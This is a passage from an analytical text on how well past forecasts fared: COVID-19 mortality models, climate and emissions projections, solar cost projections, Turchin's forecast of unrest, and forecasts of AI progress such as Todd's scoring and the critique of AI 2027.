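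The first IHME version did badly in other states too. According to *Learning as We Go* (2020), daily deaths fell outside its 95 per cent intervals in between 51 and 76 per cent of states.

The middle forecasts were also poor. Across the four models, only 10.2 per cent of these forecasts came within 10 per cent of the death count the modellers had used. This is a strict standard when deaths are few. If chance alone makes deaths vary around an average of 50 a day, a forecaster who knows that average exactly will still miss by more than 10 per cent about half the time. But chance cannot explain a success rate of one in ten, particularly in April, when hundreds of people were dying every day.

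IHME's forecasts of intensive-care beds were worse. The intervals it issued in late March for 1 April were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, yet all of them missed the actual number. The forecasts were far too high at first but too low by late April, when they showed no beds in use by mid-May. Chin and colleagues connect the early overestimates with one of the state's most criticised decisions, a 25 March directive under which hospitals discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes to free beds.

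Chin and colleagues compared the four models with the data and with one another, but not with a simple rule such as assuming that next week will be like this one. Their results show that the forecasts were inaccurate and overconfident, but not whether an official would have done better with such a rule.

### Had forecasting failed?

Three of the New York researchers, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), argued more broadly in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that epidemic forecasters had a poor record long before 2020 and kept their credibility because their errors had seldom had serious consequences. Forecasts of British deaths from the 2009 swine flu ranged from 3,100 to 65,000, and 457 people died. In 2020 New York's governor prepared for the state to need up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive-care beds. On 10 April, as intensive-care use began to fall, the state had 18,569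 COVID-19 patients in hospital and 4,908 in intensive care.

They listed the likely causes and, for each, whether modellers could do anything about it. The main ones were:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Early figures exaggerated how deadly the virus was | Corrections as better data arrive |
| Wrong assumptions | Everybody mixes equally with everybody else, which inflates the number who catch the disease | More realistic contacts, with the uncertainty stated |
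| High sensitivity | A small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in deaths | None, except to admit it |
| Narrow focus | Models count COVID-19 deaths but not delayed cancer treatment or lost jobs | Teams from several fields |
| Secrecy | Governments used models whose methods nobody had published | Open code and data |
| Groupthink | Modellers adjust inputs until the answer matches what others expect | Hardly any, because modellers can rarely register a model in advance |
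| Selective reporting | Extreme forecasts get more attention | Very little |

The list also includes programming errors, too few runs of models that use random numbers, neglect of patients' ages, a lack of medical expertise and weak evidence about the effects of earlier interventions.

All of these are plausible, but Ioannidis and colleagues did not measure how much each one contributed. Their evidence of failure has a similar weakness, since much of it consists of striking examples from the news. They compare a Massachusetts hospital's statement about Georgia, that "lifting restrictions gradually over the next month can result in over 23,000 deaths", with the 896 deaths that occurred in a month. But the statement can also mean that restrictions would be lifted over a month and the deaths would come later. In one place they mistakenly describe New York's 140,000 hospital beds as intensive-care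 beds. Their June table of forecasts about reopening includes a public-health expert's warning, later proved correct, that the country would pass 200,000 deaths in September. The table's comment on it is that daily deaths were already lower than he had said.

Ioannidis had also made a forecast that failed. In early April he estimated that COVID-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 people in the United States that season, but by late June it had killed over 116,000. Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, complained that the first version of Ioannidis's paper did not mention this. In the 25 June version, Ioannidis admits the error, blames himself for "behaving like an expert (i.e. a fool)" and describes what he had overlooked, including outbreaks in nursing homes.

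Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University who had worked with one of the Imperial modellers, also objected to treating IHME as representative of the field. He thought the Imperial models were imperfect but transparent, and a way forward. He mentioned a columnist who had accused Neil Ferguson of repeated failure by comparing the upper limits of his earlier forecasts with the number of deaths. An upper limit should be higher than the outcome nearly every time. The interval score avoids this mistake because it judges both ends of the range together. Ioannidis and colleagues cite a forecast of 50 to 150,000 human deaths from mad cow disease in Britain. The interval score would credit that forecast for including the outcome, which was near the bottom of the range, but penalize it heavily for its width.

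### Fat tails and single numbers

Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former trader whom the International Institute of Forecasters had invited to debate Ioannidis, thought that forecasters and their critics were both wrong. He argued that forecasting a pandemic's deaths as a single number is a mistake, even if the number turns out to be right. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives the reasons.

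A quantity has a fat tail if rare, extreme values account for most of the total. People's heights do not have one, since nobody is ten times taller than average. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied the death tolls of 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years, each of which killed more than 1,000 people. Among large epidemics, the chance that one kills more than *x* people falls roughly in proportion to *x* raised to the power −*α*, and they estimated *α* to be below 1. This *α* is unrelated to the one in the interval score.

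Suppose *α* is 0.9. An epidemic ten times larger is then about one-eighth as likely, so each tenfold size range adds about a quarter more to the average than the one below it. The average keeps growing as larger epidemics are included, limited only by the size of the human population. The average of past epidemics is therefore a very poor guide to the next one. Even with an *α* of about 1.13, Taleb and colleagues say, it takes 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell-shaped distribution.

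Exponential growth is one source of fat tails. If infections grow by 10 per cent a day, compounded continuously, they multiply about 400-fold in sixty days. At 8 per cent they multiply about 120-fold, and at 12 per cent about 1,340-fold. These two rates are equally far from 10 per cent, but the average of their results is 730, well above 400. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected number of deaths, and a forecaster who uses only the best guess of the rate will tend to underestimate that number.

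Taleb and colleagues think the Brier score suits yes-or-no questions but not the management of catastrophic risks, because a probability cannot exceed 1 but a loss can be almost unlimited. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening and a forecaster says 0.1 per cent. On average, this tenfold error worsens the Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. They would rather estimate the extremes directly, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for the highest plausible sea level rather than the average.

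Ioannidis and colleagues replied that serious modellers publish a whole distribution for such lopsided quantities, not a single number. They also accused Cirillo and Taleb of "astounding selection bias", because historians record the worst epidemics and forget the small ones. Taleb and colleagues answered that they had defined their subject as epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random samples of 30 from the 72 gave similar values of *α*. Resampling cannot reveal unrecorded epidemics, but missing small ones would barely change *α*, which depends on how the largest epidemics compare with each other. The missing epidemics do matter for estimating how likely a newly discovered outbreak is to become one of the large ones, and on that question Ioannidis and colleagues have the better argument.

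They also asked whether a government should prepare for an extreme with a 0.1 per cent chance or one with a 0.001 per cent chance, and at what cost. Taleb's approach requires an answer, which cannot be derived from the shape of the tail.

Taleb and colleagues had also dismissed Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, which had identified unusually good forecasters, as a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon be resolved, not to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Most questions concerned events with a chance between 10 and 90 per cent. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the winning programme's Brier scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market for analysts with access to secret information.

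Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether such forecasters can predict very rare events well. For these events they suggest other scores, such as the logarithmic score, which severely penalizes a forecaster for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. They also argue that Taleb needs probabilities too, because governments cannot guard against every imaginable disaster and someone has to judge which warnings to take seriously.

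Their own illustration supports both positions. With roughly realistic levels of skill, a policy that catches half of all real threats would raise a false alarm in 16 per cent of harmless cases if it relied on the best forecasters, and in 31 per cent with ordinary ones. For a policy that must catch 99 per cent of threats, the figures are 90 and 96 per cent. Better forecasting therefore reduces false alarms a lot when a policy can miss some threats, but only a little when it must catch nearly all of them.

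### Seven models out of 386

Ioannidis and his critics argued mostly from selected models and examples. For *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (2021), Friedman, Liu and colleagues instead searched for every public model and screened 386. Only seven met their conditions, which included covering at least five countries and keeping dated copies of old forecasts. Most of the others could not be scored because nobody outside the teams could establish what the models had predicted and when.

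For forecasts made in October 2020, the median error in total deaths was 1.0 per cent after one week and 26.9 per cent after twelve. Forecasts of when deaths would peak were typically off by 8 days when made one week ahead and by 29 days when made eight weeks ahead. Friedman and colleagues called the performance surprisingly good. They belonged to the IHME team, whose model was one of the seven compared and among the most accurate at twelve weeks. But they published their code so others could check the comparison.

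Errors look small when measured against total deaths, because the total includes everyone who died before the forecast. Suppose 100,000 people have died, a model predicts 10,000 more deaths in six weeks, and 20,000 occur. The model missed half of the new deaths, but its error in the total is only 8 per cent. Friedman and colleagues also shifted each forecast to start from the recorded total. They did not compare the models with a simple rule, so their figures show how fast accuracy declines but not how much better the models were than such a rule.

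### The American forecast hub

The best evidence on that question comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up in April 2020. Teams submitted weekly forecasts in the same format, and the hub kept them all. It held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

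Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. They included the 28 models that had taken part in at least 60 per cent of the weeks. The baseline predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's, with intervals based on past week-to-week changes. The hub also published a combined forecast, or ensemble, which from July 2020 was the median of all the models' forecasts. One extreme forecast usually affects the median less than the average. If three models predict 80, 100 and 400 deaths, their average is 193, but their median is 100.

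Seventeen of the 25 models, or about two-thirds, beat the baseline, three of them by 2 per cent or less. The worst model had more than three times the baseline's error. If the baseline itself, another naive rule and the ensemble are included, 18 of 28 entries beat the baseline.

| Forecast | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model (UMass-MechBayes) | 0.63 | 93% |
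| IHME | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

The ensemble had 39 per cent less error than the baseline and was the only forecast to beat it in every state and territory. It was rarely the best forecast for a given week and place, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Despite the earlier criticism, IHME's forecasts over these eighteen months were clearly more useful than assuming no change, although they were still badly overconfident. The baseline's intervals were better calibrated than those of all but three of the other entries, so most teams could have improved their intervals just by looking at the size of past changes in the numbers.

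The results give little support to any simple explanation of why some models did better. Four of the seven best single models used extra data, such as people's movements, and three did not. Some represented how the disease spreads, while others mostly extended the trend. Cramer and colleagues could not test individual causes because the teams differed in too many ways at once.

Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead, and for the two teams that regularly looked twenty weeks ahead in all fifty states, the error was 2.9 to 4 times larger. But the baseline's accuracy fell faster. Eleven entries had a lower average error than the baseline at one week, and nineteen did at four weeks. This makes sense, because next week usually resembles last week, and a model has more chance to be useful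 once conditions have had time to change.

The forecasts were worst during waves, when officials needed them most. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. During some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, even the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained the outcome less than 80 per cent of the time. Good average scores partly reflect the many weeks in which little changed. But scoring only the turning points would reward anyone who predicts a dramatic turn every week.

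### Cases, influenza and later seasons

Infections were harder to predict than deaths, because deaths follow infections by several weeks and forecasters can see them coming. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, a 2024 evaluation of about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, found that ensembles again did best. But as infections rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than half of the observed values.

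*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, also from 2024, found that about two-thirds of the models of case numbers failed to beat a "no change" rule, a third failed to beat a straight-line trend, and combining models brought no advantage. The apparent conflict with the hub's results may come from what each study measured. This one scored cases, while the hub study scored deaths. It also used the average percentage error of single-number forecasts, which favours forecasts that are too low. If the true number is 100, the lowest possible forecast, zero, is 100 per cent off, while a forecast of 400 is 300 per cent off. The measure also ignores stated uncertainty, which is most of what the hub asked for.

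Influenza forecasts have a mixed record too. Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues reported in 2024 on FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting project, after it switched to predicting hospital admissions. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the 2021–22 season, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The ensemble, which combines the models' forecasts, ranked second in one season and fifth in the other. An ensemble is a safe choice for a health agency that doesn't know in advance which model will do well, but it is not always the best one. In Europe's COVID-19 hub, Katharine Sherratt and colleagues found in 2023 that the ensemble beat 83 per cent of the individual models' forecasts of cases and 91 per cent of their forecasts of deaths.

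In 2025 researchers at Google used a language model to write and improve forecasting programs automatically, and reported that 14 of them beat the American hub's ensemble at predicting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. They ran this comparison after the season ended, whereas the hub's teams had to submit forecasts every week before the outcomes were known. The two records would be comparable only if the programs entered the hub and forecast a season under the same conditions.

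## Checking old projections against what happened

Epidemic forecasters learn within weeks how well they did. People who project the climate or the cost of energy have to wait ten years or more, and by then actual conditions usually differ from the ones they assumed. Testers therefore have to separate the model's errors from errors in those assumptions, and climate scientists have found a good way to do this.

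### Seventeen projections of warming

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared old projections of the world's average temperature with the thermometer record. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and found eleven, which contained fourteen projections. They added three from the first reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The seventeen projections were published between 1970 and 2001. Each comparison starts in the year of publication, so the modellers could not have tuned their models to the temperatures used to test them.

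Ten of the seventeen projections were consistent with the observed warming. Four showed too much warming and three too little.

But a climate model does not predict how much coal people will burn. The modeller supplies future emissions as an input, and the model calculates the warming. The link between the two is radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts. Hausfather and colleagues therefore calculated, for each projection and for the real world:

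*implied response = 3.7 × warming ÷ rise in forcing*

This is the warming, in degrees, that would accompany a doubling of carbon dioxide at the rate seen in that projection or record. It tests the physics separately from the guess about emissions. The table shows the calculation with invented figures for a thirty-year period.

| | Warming | Rise in forcing | Implied response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.6 °C | 1.0 | 2.2 °C |
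| Model A | 0.9 °C | 1.5 | 2.2 °C |
| Model B | 0.6 °C | 0.7 | 3.2 °C |

Model A overestimated the warming by 50%, but only because its makers expected more greenhouse gas than there was. Model B got the temperature exactly right because two errors cancelled out, and it would get the temperature wrong if it were given the correct forcing.

After this correction, fourteen of the seventeen projections were consistent with observations. The best-known case resembles model A. In 1988 James Hansen of NASA told the United States Senate about a model he had run with three emissions scenarios. Scenario B, which he considered the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing rose 27 per cent faster than actual forcing, mainly because methane and halocarbons (gases used in refrigerators and spray cans) increased less than he had assumed. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21,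 so the model warmed roughly 21 per cent too much for each unit of forcing. About a third of this excess may come from the comparison itself, because the model reported air temperatures everywhere, while the records use water temperatures at sea, which rise more slowly. The rest is within the uncertainty.

Several models from the 1970s resemble model B. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, so they responded too strongly, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. After the correction, the score of a 1970 projection by Syukuro Manabe fell from 0.84 to 0.51, while the score of Hansen's Scenario B rose from 0.48 to 0.79. The average over all seventeen stayed at 0.69. One of the researchers wrote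 on the blog RealClimate (2019) that the results should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The later projections support that claim better than the early ones.

The test behind the count of fourteen was also a little lenient. A projection passed if the 95 per cent range for its difference from observations included zero, so greater uncertainty made passing easier. The 2001 projection passed although its corrected skill score could lie anywhere between −0.13 and 0.98. Three of the seventeen projections came from a single model, Hansen's, and one of those, Scenario C, failed after the correction. Its forcing stops rising around 2000, and the correction formula, which assumes that warming stays proportional to forcing, does not work when the assumed path differs so much from the real one.

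It is easy to beat a forecast of no change when the world is warming. But in the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would have predicted the wrong direction. Modellers got information from physics that was missing from the temperature record.

Most of the seventeen projections assumed too much carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. A tester can correct such errors because emissions are inputs to the model. This is much harder with World3, which calculates its own industrial output and pollution. Replacing those with recorded figures would remove much of what the test is meant to check.

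### Why emissions grew more slowly than projected

Climate modellers take their emissions projections from integrated assessment models of the economy and energy. In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) checked two collections of these projections, one that accompanied the IPCC's 2014 report and the newer shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs). They looked only at baseline scenarios, in which governments adopt no climate policies. From 2005 to 2017, carbon dioxide emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83 per cent of the baseline scenarios in the first collection and 73 per cent in the second.

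To find the cause, they split emissions into four factors:

*emissions = people × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon dioxide per unit of energy*

This formula, the Kaya identity, is true by definition, so the errors in the four growth rates add up to the error in the growth rate of emissions. Suppose a scenario projects that income per person will grow by 2.5 per cent a year, but it grows by 1.7 per cent and the other three factors grow as projected. Emissions then grow 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than projected, and after twelve years they are about 9 per cent below the projection.

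The scenarios' main error was in income per person. They were quite accurate on population and, for the world as a whole, on energy per unit of income, and they slightly overestimated carbon dioxide per unit of energy. All the SSP baselines overestimated growth in income per person in every region, as did most of the older ones everywhere except Asia. The financial crisis explains only part of this. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 nearly removes the error for rich countries but makes little difference in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America.

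Governments did adopt climate policies such as solar subsidies, so emissions below a no-policy baseline don't necessarily show that a model was wrong. But those policies hardly explain why incomes grew more slowly than projected. Most of the scenarios start in 2005 but were published in 2014 or later, so several of the years they got wrong had already passed by then.

### Was RCP8.5 "business as usual"?

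The best-known high scenario, RCP8.5, is named for its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. To reach that level, the world would have to burn roughly five times as much coal by then. RCP8.5 was one of four pathways that climate scientists used for their experiments, and many studies compared it with a low pathway. This gave readers the impression that the world was heading for RCP8.5 and that the gap between the two was the benefit of climate policy. Burgess and colleagues note that the 2018 US National Climate Assessment avoided the phrase "business as usual" but used RCP8.5 as a reference in the same way.

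Using RCP8.5 as a reference had some basis, because it was the closest of the four pathways to the median baseline in the IPCC's 2014 collection. But that median was too high. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that nobody should use RCP8.5 as a reference any more, and that lower pathways leading to about 3 °C of warming by 2100 were more realistic. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues argued the same year that RCP8.5 was still the best match for total emissions up to 2050. Burgess and colleagues answered that this was true only if emissions from land use, such as clearing forests, turned out substantially higher than in any of the SSPs.

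In April 2026 the scenario's designers presented the set of scenarios that climate models will run for the next IPCC reports, and left out the old high scenario, by then called SSP5-8.5 (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*). Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, quote the designers as saying that such emissions "have become implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy.

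On 16 May President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had "admitted" that its projections were wrong. Prater (2026), in *Factcheck*, points out that the committee, the IPCC, does not make the scenarios and had published no such statement. The world is still on course for 2.5 to 3 °C of warming. The new high scenario is lower than the old one, but IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* warns that it could still lead to more than 4 °C of warming by 2100 because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

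The same argument has already begun over the replacement for RCP8.5. In September Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* that the new "forecasts" were alarming. Roger Pielke Jr. (2026), one of Burgess's co-authors, objected in *Fool Us Once* that these were scenarios, not forecasts, and feared that the new high scenario would bring RCP8.5 back into the debate. He is right that "forecasts" is the wrong word, and RCP8.5 became "business as usual" through the same kind of loose wording.

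It is harder to tell whether RCP8.5 was ever a sensible guess about a world without climate policy, because that world did not happen. But the shortfall in income suggests that the guess was too high.

### The price of solar power

The falling cost of renewable energy, which helped to make RCP8.5 implausible, surprised most energy modellers. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine teams in a single comparison project, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 per cent a year, and none was as high as 6 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year.

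| Yearly fall in cost | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 23% |
| 6% (more than any projection) | 46% |
| 15% (actual) | 80% |

Many of the models included Wright's law, an observed regularity in which a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its total production doubles. But a model that takes future costs into account may build solar power faster than any real economy could. To prevent this, the modellers limited how fast solar power could spread and set a floor on its cost. Real prices have repeatedly fallen through those floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence that such floors exist, and they note that the limits always push the results towards expensive and scarce renewable energy.

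Errors in projecting how much solar power people will install add to the error in projecting its cost. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, five doublings in ten years cut it by two-thirds, but two doublings cut it by only about a third. A modeller who used the right learning rate but expected two doublings instead of five would still badly overestimate the cost. Testers could find out how much of the cost error came from this by rerunning the old models with the number of panels people actually installed, as Hausfather and colleagues did in effect with forcing.

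Way and colleagues did this with their own method, a version of Wright's law that also gives a range of uncertainty. Earlier work had checked the method on 50 technologies. For each of many past dates, the researchers fitted the law using only the data available at the time, then forecast up to 20 years ahead. Over about 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as predicted. When Way and colleagues applied the method to solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95 per cent range.

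The comparison favored the method because these tests used the actual later production, while the energy models also projected how much people would build. But a forecast published in 2010 used a simpler version of Wright's law to predict solar costs in 2020, and Way and colleagues report that it was far more accurate than any of the energy models' projections.

The choice of technologies also involves some hindsight. Most technologies do not get steadily cheaper. After inflation, fossil fuels cost about the same as they did 140 years ago, capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Energy models were more accurate on fossil fuels than on solar power. In 2010, it would have been a mistake to expect steep cost declines for every alternative to coal.

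The errors have continued. pv magazine reports a later check of 150 scenarios from 40 studies of solar, wind and battery costs. A few tracked the fall in the price of large solar plants from 2020 to 2022, but none projected the sharp drop that followed when polysilicon, the main raw material for solar panels, became cheap again.

### A forecast of unrest

In 2010 Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had turned to the mathematical study of history, wrote in *Nature* that the United States and western Europe were likely to become less and less stable over the next decade. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, judged the forecast accurate.

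The forecast rests on a theory by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who compared revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds up slowly and can be measured, but nobody can predict the event that sets off the eruption. The measure of pressure, the Political Stress Indicator, has three parts:

*political stress = popular distress × competition within the elite × weakness of the state*

Popular distress rises when wages lag behind national income per person, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Competition within the elite rises when there are more rich and ambitious people for each government post and those people have less income each. The state weakens as its debt grows and fewer people trust it. The indicator multiplies these three parts, so a rise of a quarter in each nearly doubles it.

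Turchin and Korotayev used yearly counts of anti-government demonstrations and riots from an international database. After 2010, both became about ten times as frequent in the United States and Britain, and they also increased in France, Italy and Spain. The forecast deserves some credit because unrest had been declining in these countries for 25 to 40 years, so extending the trend or assuming no change would have given a wrong prediction.

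Turchin's 2010 prediction deserves less credit than he gives it, for several reasons. It gave no figure, no list of events that would count and no probability beyond "likely", so a larger or smaller rise would also have fitted it. He published the details of the American model in 2013, with a curve that uses data up to 2011. The event counts had also fallen to very low levels by 2010, so they had little room to fall further.

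The counts are uncertain. The database has various biases, which its compilers acknowledge, so Turchin and Korotayev compared its counts of American riots with those in another database, and the broad trends matched. But that comparison stops in 2010, while the counts used for the test run to 2018. It therefore cannot show whether the later rise is partly due to better reporting, for example because more newspapers had become searchable.

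Other theories also predict the same thing. Turchin believes that American violence follows a second cycle of about 50 years, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which made another peak due around 2020. He left this cycle out of the model for simplicity. Someone who knew nothing about wages or debt could therefore have made the same forecast by adding 50 years to the last peak. Unrest also rose in all five countries after 2010, although their earlier peaks came at quite different times. A shared cause, such as the financial crisis or the spread of social media, would explain this more easily than separate pressures that happened to peak at once. The indicator leaves out influences from abroad.

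Turchin and Korotayev also list about twenty historical cases that fit the theory. A crisis occurred in nearly all of them, so the list can't show how often the indicator rose without a crisis following.

Turchin's forecast has been described more precisely since the events. After the protests over the killing of George Floyd in 2020, Turchin and Korotayev added a postscript saying that the forecast concerned the whole decade, not any particular year. But in a 2025 paper on Japan, Turchin and Georg Orlandi described it as a successful forecast, made ten years ahead, of an outbreak of American instability in 2020. Turchin (2020) did post the data and program for the reassessment, so a sceptic can repeat the calculation with other counts.

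### Eighteen months of forecasts about AI

Forecasts of artificial intelligence are much more recent, but many give numbers and dates. Benjamin Todd scored about 18 months of these forecasts, including his own, and found that almost everybody had expected too little progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The table shows some of the figures. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems.

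| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes four times in five | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
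| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

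Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. Todd blames much of his own error on expecting a fast trend to slow towards its earlier rate, a mistake similar to the solar modellers'. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

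One of the boldest forecasts did comparatively well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that reach human level within a few years and then, as Understanding AI summarises it, rapidly improve themselves. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Across all the predictions, though, the project estimated that events had moved more slowly than in the scenario, at 70 to 90 per cent of its speed. The scenario described what the project considered the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than its median forecast.

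The model behind its dates drew sharper criticism. It projected the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, and so on, and infinitely many doublings take 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months in total. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date and that the data hardly affect the result. For example, the curve takes 27 months to get from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a month of work, about 167 hours. Starting from one-minute tasks, it takes 38 months. A starting point sixty times shorter therefore delays the date by less than a year, while with a constant doubling time of 5 months it would delay it by two and a half years.

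The team accepted some of the criticism and revised the model, but still expected progress to speed up. The early results show that progress was fast, but they do not settle this dispute, because a steady fast trend and an accelerating one look much alike over 18 months, like the two simplified economies with different resource stocks.

A different set of forecasts gives the opposite result to Todd's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By August, five had reached their deadlines and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses all expected progress too soon, including forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two results are compatible because loud predictions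 often come from company leaders, whom Todd also found too optimistic, and because the ledger counts something that happens six months late as a miss.

### What made the checks possible

| Field | What limits the possible outcomes | Records of the inputs | Numbers published in advance | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming | Conservation of energy | Good, for greenhouse gases | Temperatures and carbon dioxide, in print | Emissions too high, little bias in the physics |
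| Emissions | Only an identity that is true by definition | Good | Yes, in databases | Income growth too high |
| Solar costs | A regularity seen in some technologies | Good | Yes, in databases | Costs too high |
| Unrest | Nothing comparable | Good for wages and debt | One sentence, with the model's details later | Right direction, no stated size |
| AI | Nothing comparable | Partial | Yes, for forecasting panels and *AI 2027* | Mostly too slow, company leaders too fast |

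Checking these projections first required published numbers. Without the 2,905 archived rates, the solar modellers could have said they had always expected large falls in cost. Turchin's forecast is the hardest of the five to judge, mainly because it has no published numbers.

A tester can use recorded inputs to find where an error came from, as with the correction for forcing and the Kaya identity. This is harder for AI because forecasters disagree about whether progress depends mainly on computing power, money or research talent, and companies keep some of those figures secret.

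Climate modellers could rely on physical laws, which have no equivalent in the other fields. Carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way whatever people believe about it, so a relationship fitted before 1970 still held in 2017. Wright's law has held for solar panels but failed for nuclear power. Goldstone's theory has to carry over from seventeenth-century England to a democracy with social media. World3 is closer to these last two than to the climate models, because the relationships that cause its collapse describe how people and economies respond to scarcity.

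### Which projections get checked

We can learn little about forecasts in general from even a careful check if the forecasts people check are unusually successful. Suppose twenty people each made a yes-or-no forecast in 2010 by tossing a coin, and ten were right. If eight of those ten later publish an assessment of their forecast, but only two of the ten who were wrong do, the published record will show eight successes out of ten. Turchin's forecast could be part of such a record, because it is hard to imagine him or anyone else writing a paper about his sentence in *Nature* if the 2010s had been quiet.

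Critics can bias the sample in the other direction by choosing famous failures. Solar power gets so much attention partly because the projections were so wrong, and a list of widely publicized predictions will mostly contain extreme ones. In both cases, a forecast's outcome or fame affects whether anyone checks it.

Hausfather and colleagues avoided much of this problem by setting rules for inclusion and taking every paper that met them, whatever its result. But they could only include projections that had been published in enough detail to check. The RfF model would fail any such rule, and most of the COVID-19 models that Friedman and colleagues screened failed theirs. Teams that publish their numbers may also be more careful in other ways. If so, the projections that nobody can check are probably worse than the ones in this section.

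## Testing what a model says a policy will do

A government that consults a model usually wants to know what difference a policy would make. The modeller runs the model with and without the policy and subtracts one result from the other. Testers can check a projection of the climate or of solar costs against what happened, but they can't check a policy's effect this way, because it is the difference between two histories and only one of them happens. The other is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under the policy that wasn't followed. If a country locks down and 40,000 people die, no record shows how many would have died without the lockdown.

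A model can therefore predict the outcome correctly and still be wrong about the policy's effect. It may get the 40,000 deaths right but attribute a fall in infections to the lockdown when the fall had begun earlier because frightened people were staying at home.

### The Lucas critique

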